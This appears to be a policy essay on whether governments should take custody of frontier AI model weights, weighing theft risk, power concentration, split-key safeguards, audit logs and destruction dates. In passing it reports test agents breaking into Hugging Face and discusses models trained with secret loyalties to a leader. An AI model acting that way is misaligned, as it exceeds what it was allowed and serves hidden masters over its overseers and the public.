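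The chance of a residual copy is easier to study, at least when the developer is honest. Two teams could search the developer's systems separately. Suppose one team finds 40 copies and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has then found 60 per cent of the first team's copies. If it also found 60 per cent of all copies, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 46 different copies between them, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method would not expose a deliberately hidden copy, because both teams would probably miss it.

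Attackers also respond to what a government does. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a related question, whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner. The project could even be easier to steal from if it grew large enough, because every extra employee and building gives attackers another way in.

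Centralising might therefore change who steals the weights more than whether anyone does. Forethought thinks stronger security would shut out many weaker groups, but China might be no less likely to get the weights, because it has great resources and would have a stronger motive. The same could be true of government custody, which would be worth having if the main fear were criminals or terrorists, but worth much less if it were a rival state.

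### What a state could do with exclusive access

Leaders who seize power have usually needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped a coup by refusing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do enough of these people's work for a small group to seize power without their help. They describe three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties trained into a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful abilities.

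Government custody of model weights could concentrate power. Officials with the weights could train the model to obey them, and outsiders would find it hard to detect the change. The government may also become the model's only user if the developer deletes its copies, whereas a developer that keeps them can do anything with the model that the state can. Custody is useful against theft only if those copies are deleted, so the arrangement that best protects against theft also gives the government the most exclusive power.

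Forethought, arguing against a single project, adds that it would remove competing developers, who have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a reason to expose it. Forethought also argues that a single project would work more closely with the government, partly because one president can supervise one project far more closely than five. Belfield, who supports a joint allied project, accepts that it would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to one.

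Rules could limit a merged project's power, but Forethought points out that these would be policy choices and therefore easy to reverse. A company that has to sell its best models to survive can't easily hoard them, whereas a government monopoly could do so just by changing its policy. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful on balance, but it calls the question very uncertain and published the analysis as a rough research note.

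A vault is much less dangerous than the project Forethought described, which would have most of the West's AI chips and researchers. One stored model would not give anyone control of a country, particularly if rival companies were about to release something similar. The Effective Altruism Forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will match Mythos's hacking ability. That would end any government monopoly, though the post warns that smaller groups could then cause serious political disruption.

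The danger grows if custody becomes routine. A state that took each new leading model as it appeared, and made the developer delete its own copy, would stay ahead permanently even if every model became outdated within a year. It could also use each model before the public knew what it could do.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raised the same worry in more general terms, warning that central control over AI chips could help governments suppress dissent and that companies might capture the controlling agency for their own benefit. Both could happen without a coup. For example, an agency could use a model with exceptional hacking ability to read journalists' messages for years while elections continued as normal.

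### Companies as holders

Leaving the weights with the developer also leaves power in a few people's hands. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) includes a scenario in which a company builds a system powerful enough to undermine the US government, and the company's leaders use it to take power. A company's customers may know nothing about the models it uses internally. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, an expert told CBS News that events inside frontier companies now clearly affect everyone outside them (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*).

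Elected governments have a better claim than private companies to make decisions with such wide effects. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes moving power from private actors to publicly accountable governments as a significant aim of regulation, but warns that narrow political interests or corrupt and authoritarian regimes could abuse that power. Accountability also depends on people finding out what happened, which is much less likely if an intelligence agency holds the weights than if an ordinary department does.

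A company's misuse of a model is probably easier to correct than a government's, as long as the state remains stronger than the company. Police can search a company, courts can break it up, and competitors can hire away its staff, whereas a government controls the police and can classify the evidence. If a model ever made a company stronger than the state, the argument for taking the model away would be very strong. Taking the weights would not be enough, though, because the company would still know how to train another model.

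Supporters of custody reply that only governments can provide the security that the most valuable models need. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government assistance. *AI Security Priorities* likewise says that no single company can handle state threats. Like Mitch and colleagues, it proposes giving developers access to government intelligence and vetting. It also proposes public spending on protection that no company could justify commercially.

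A government could give all of this help while the weights stay where they are. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority and partnerships between government and companies as the sixth. None of its top ten priorities would put weights in government hands. Some of its authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies and governments, so they have a commercial interest in several of the recommendations. The need for state help is still well supported, but it does not by itself justify custody.

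### Whether a stored model would stay in storage

A disconnected drive would lose its security advantage if officials found a use for the model, and the NSA has reportedly found one for Anthropic's Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, reported that they were teaching officials to use the model and building custom applications. This was happening even though the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

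The episode shows that if a government seized a model because it was exceptionally good at hacking, the government's own hackers would be strongly tempted to use it. Officials wanted to restrict Mythos because it could find and exploit software flaws, and the NSA wanted to use it for the same reason.

An agency's access to a model is also easier to interrupt when it goes through the developer than when the agency holds the weights itself. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits, though they may have kept access to earlier versions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency with its own copy and its own chips could have kept using the model unless its superiors found out and stopped it.

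A stored model loses its advantage over time, which adds to the pressure to use it. If a model is likely to be ahead of its rivals for only a year, six months in a vault uses up half of that lead. An agency director facing a terrorist plot or a war would argue that the government was wasting a tool it already owned. The government loses little by leaving the model unused in quiet periods, so the rule against using it would be hardest to keep in an emergency.

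Defensive work makes the boundary harder to hold, because the search for a software flaw is the same whether the finder reports it or exploits it. An agency allowed to look for flaws would accumulate ways into other people's computers, and someone would have to decide what to do with each one. Defensive work does not require custody, because Anthropic had been giving government specialists limited access to Mythos for this purpose since April 2026.

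An agency that wanted to use a model might also exaggerate its dangers to justify seizing it. If a frank report could lead to a seizure, developers would have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal a dangerous ability, or to describe the results vaguely. A law could reduce both problems by barring any agency that recommends a seizure from ever using the seized model.

Withholding hardware would do little to stop an intelligence service from secretly using a model, because it could easily afford the few chips needed to run one. Secret use would be hard only if the agency lacked the file, the keys, or people willing to break the rule.

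### Safeguards against the custodian

The agency that keeps the drives should have no military, intelligence or police work, so that its staff gain nothing from running the model. Forethought suggests a similar limit for a merged AGI project, which could train and test models but would have to share them with companies that sell the services. Separating custody from use would work well against an ambitious department, but badly against a president who can give orders to both agencies or replace the custodian's head.

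In the five-holder arrangement, the president needs one part of the key from a holder outside the executive, which could be the court, the congressional auditors or the developer. If each of those three would independently refuse an improper request 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all three refuse is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, so the president would succeed 27 per cent of the time. Requiring four parts instead of three would cut the president's chance of success to 2.8 per cent, because at least two of the outside holders would have to give in.

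The stricter rule makes accidental loss more likely. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing its part, the chance of losing the file rises from about 0.12 per cent to 2.3 per cent, because losing two parts would now be enough to make the file unrecoverable. The stricter rule is worth this added risk unless the model is evidence in a criminal case.

US constitutional law limits who can hold part of the key to the vault. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress veto executive decisions. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that the head of the Government Accountability Office could not exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove him. A president could use both cases to challenge a law that gave Congress or its auditors a veto over opening the vault. A law would be safer from such a challenge if it had the auditors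 witness each opening and gave a second court the part of the key they would have held.

Judges are better placed to decide on access, since they already approve search warrants, but the record of secret courts is mixed. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that authorises American intelligence surveillance refused only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 requests. Its defenders say judges send weak requests back and government lawyers withdraw others. But the court usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A judge asked to authorise access to stored weights should hear from someone whose job is to argue against it.

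A usage log that the custodian can't rewrite would make secret use riskier for anyone who tried it, especially if the log recorded computing time as well as names. If the approved tests needed 200 hours on the enclave's chips and the log showed 900, somebody would have to account for the other 700. But logs only reveal misuse after it happens, which would be too late if officials had used a model for something irreversible. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court recorded that the FBI had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times. The records let auditors count the searches but had not prevented them.

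Outside inspectors need the authority to enter without notice, the skill to understand what they see, and protection from the people they inspect. That protection is fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit departments from within, without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later ruled this unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Inspectors also need to know the rules they are holding a custodian to, and current practice is very secretive. Conner notes that the American framework for access to new models is unpublished, which leaves outsiders unsure which models it covers and whether developers may share them with other governments.

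**Time limits and destruction dates.** An expiry date suits a model that will lose most of its value within a year or two. Governments have kept smallpox virus more than 25 years past its destruction date because they could do so simply by putting off a decision. A custody law could instead make destruction the default unless a court approved another six months. The three key holders outside the executive could enforce the deadline by destroying their parts of the key, if they acted before anyone decrypted the weights.

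Two of these five safeguards, the outside keys and the expiry date that the key holders can enforce, still work when the threat comes from the president. The other three depend on officials obeying the law or on someone acting on the logs and the inspectors' findings. All five become much weaker once the model is in daily use, because the key holders have already consented and every use looks routine.

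### Custody against the alternatives

The table applies the earlier figures to six arrangements. The assumed yearly theft risk is 10 per cent for the developer, halved to 5 per cent under state protection, 2 per cent for the government and 5 per cent for a private custodian. The assumed chance that a residual copy survives deletion is 50 per cent. Different inputs could change the order of the arrangements.

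| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Could the state misuse the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Government takes a copy and the developer keeps its own | 11.8% | Yes |
| Government takes a copy and the developer deletes its own | 6.9% | Yes, perhaps as the only user |
| State protects the developer's site | 5% | Only with the developer's help, or by taking a copy |
| Preservation order with audit | 10% | Only with the developer's help, or by taking a copy |
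| Private custodian takes a copy and the developer deletes its own | 9.8% | Only by compelling or deceiving the custodian |
| Destruction | 5% | Only if it has secretly kept a copy |

A vault with no theft risk would still leave a 5 per cent risk from the residual copy. Under these assumptions, state protection that halves the developer's risk would do as well, and nobody would have to prove a deletion. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the US government to treat security at frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several developers, but acknowledges that its researchers are not security experts.

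Protecting the developer's site is the better choice when the company is willing and the main danger is foreign theft. If the company itself is the danger, it is a bad choice because the state would spend public money guarding a model for people it doesn't trust. In either case, the law should keep government guards and vetting officers away from readable weights.

A preservation order suits an investigation because it keeps the evidence, creates no new copy, and is easy to reverse if officials are wrong. It improves security only if the audit leads to repairs, and a dishonest developer could secretly keep using the model. Officials could combine it with an order to suspend the service. The June 2026 export controls kept Anthropic's two models offline for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

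No non-government organisation currently serves as a custodian of frontier weights, but a legislature could adapt a proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under this proposal, government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would check developers' practices but would not hold their weights. Ball also doubts that anyone could achieve absolute control over AI development.

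Private custody would help most where citizens fear their own government more than foreign spies. A private body can challenge an improper demand in court, and its staff don't work for the president. But it would have weaker counterintelligence, and a court order could still force it to give access to the weights. Competition, which Ball values as a way to test different approaches, could push custodians to cut costs. If three custodians each held a copy with an independent 5 per cent yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14 per cent. They could avoid the added risk of multiple copies by each holding part of the decryption key while one heavily guarded site kept the encrypted file.

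Sharing custody among several countries would also make it harder for one leader to misuse the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a more ambitious arrangement in which countries develop AGI together. For a single stored model, allied governments could hold some parts of the decryption key. Each would need a reason to refuse an improper request from a more powerful ally, and such a refusal is hardest to count on in wartime.

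Destruction matches the perfect vault in the table, because both leave only the residual copy. It also removes the temptation to use the model. It is the better choice when nobody needs the model as evidence or for defensive work, and the developer is unlikely to train the same thing again. Its great disadvantage is that officials can't undo a mistake. Storing the encrypted weights briefly, with destruction as the default, would give a court time to hear objections.

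The case for government custody is strongest when a developer can't or won't protect a dangerous model, investigators need it preserved, and few copies exist. One example is a bankrupt company whose engineers are leaving. Another is a company whose executives are suspected of using the model in a crime, because a preservation order would leave the evidence with the suspects. In both cases, a court could specify the purpose and end date of custody before the government took the weights.
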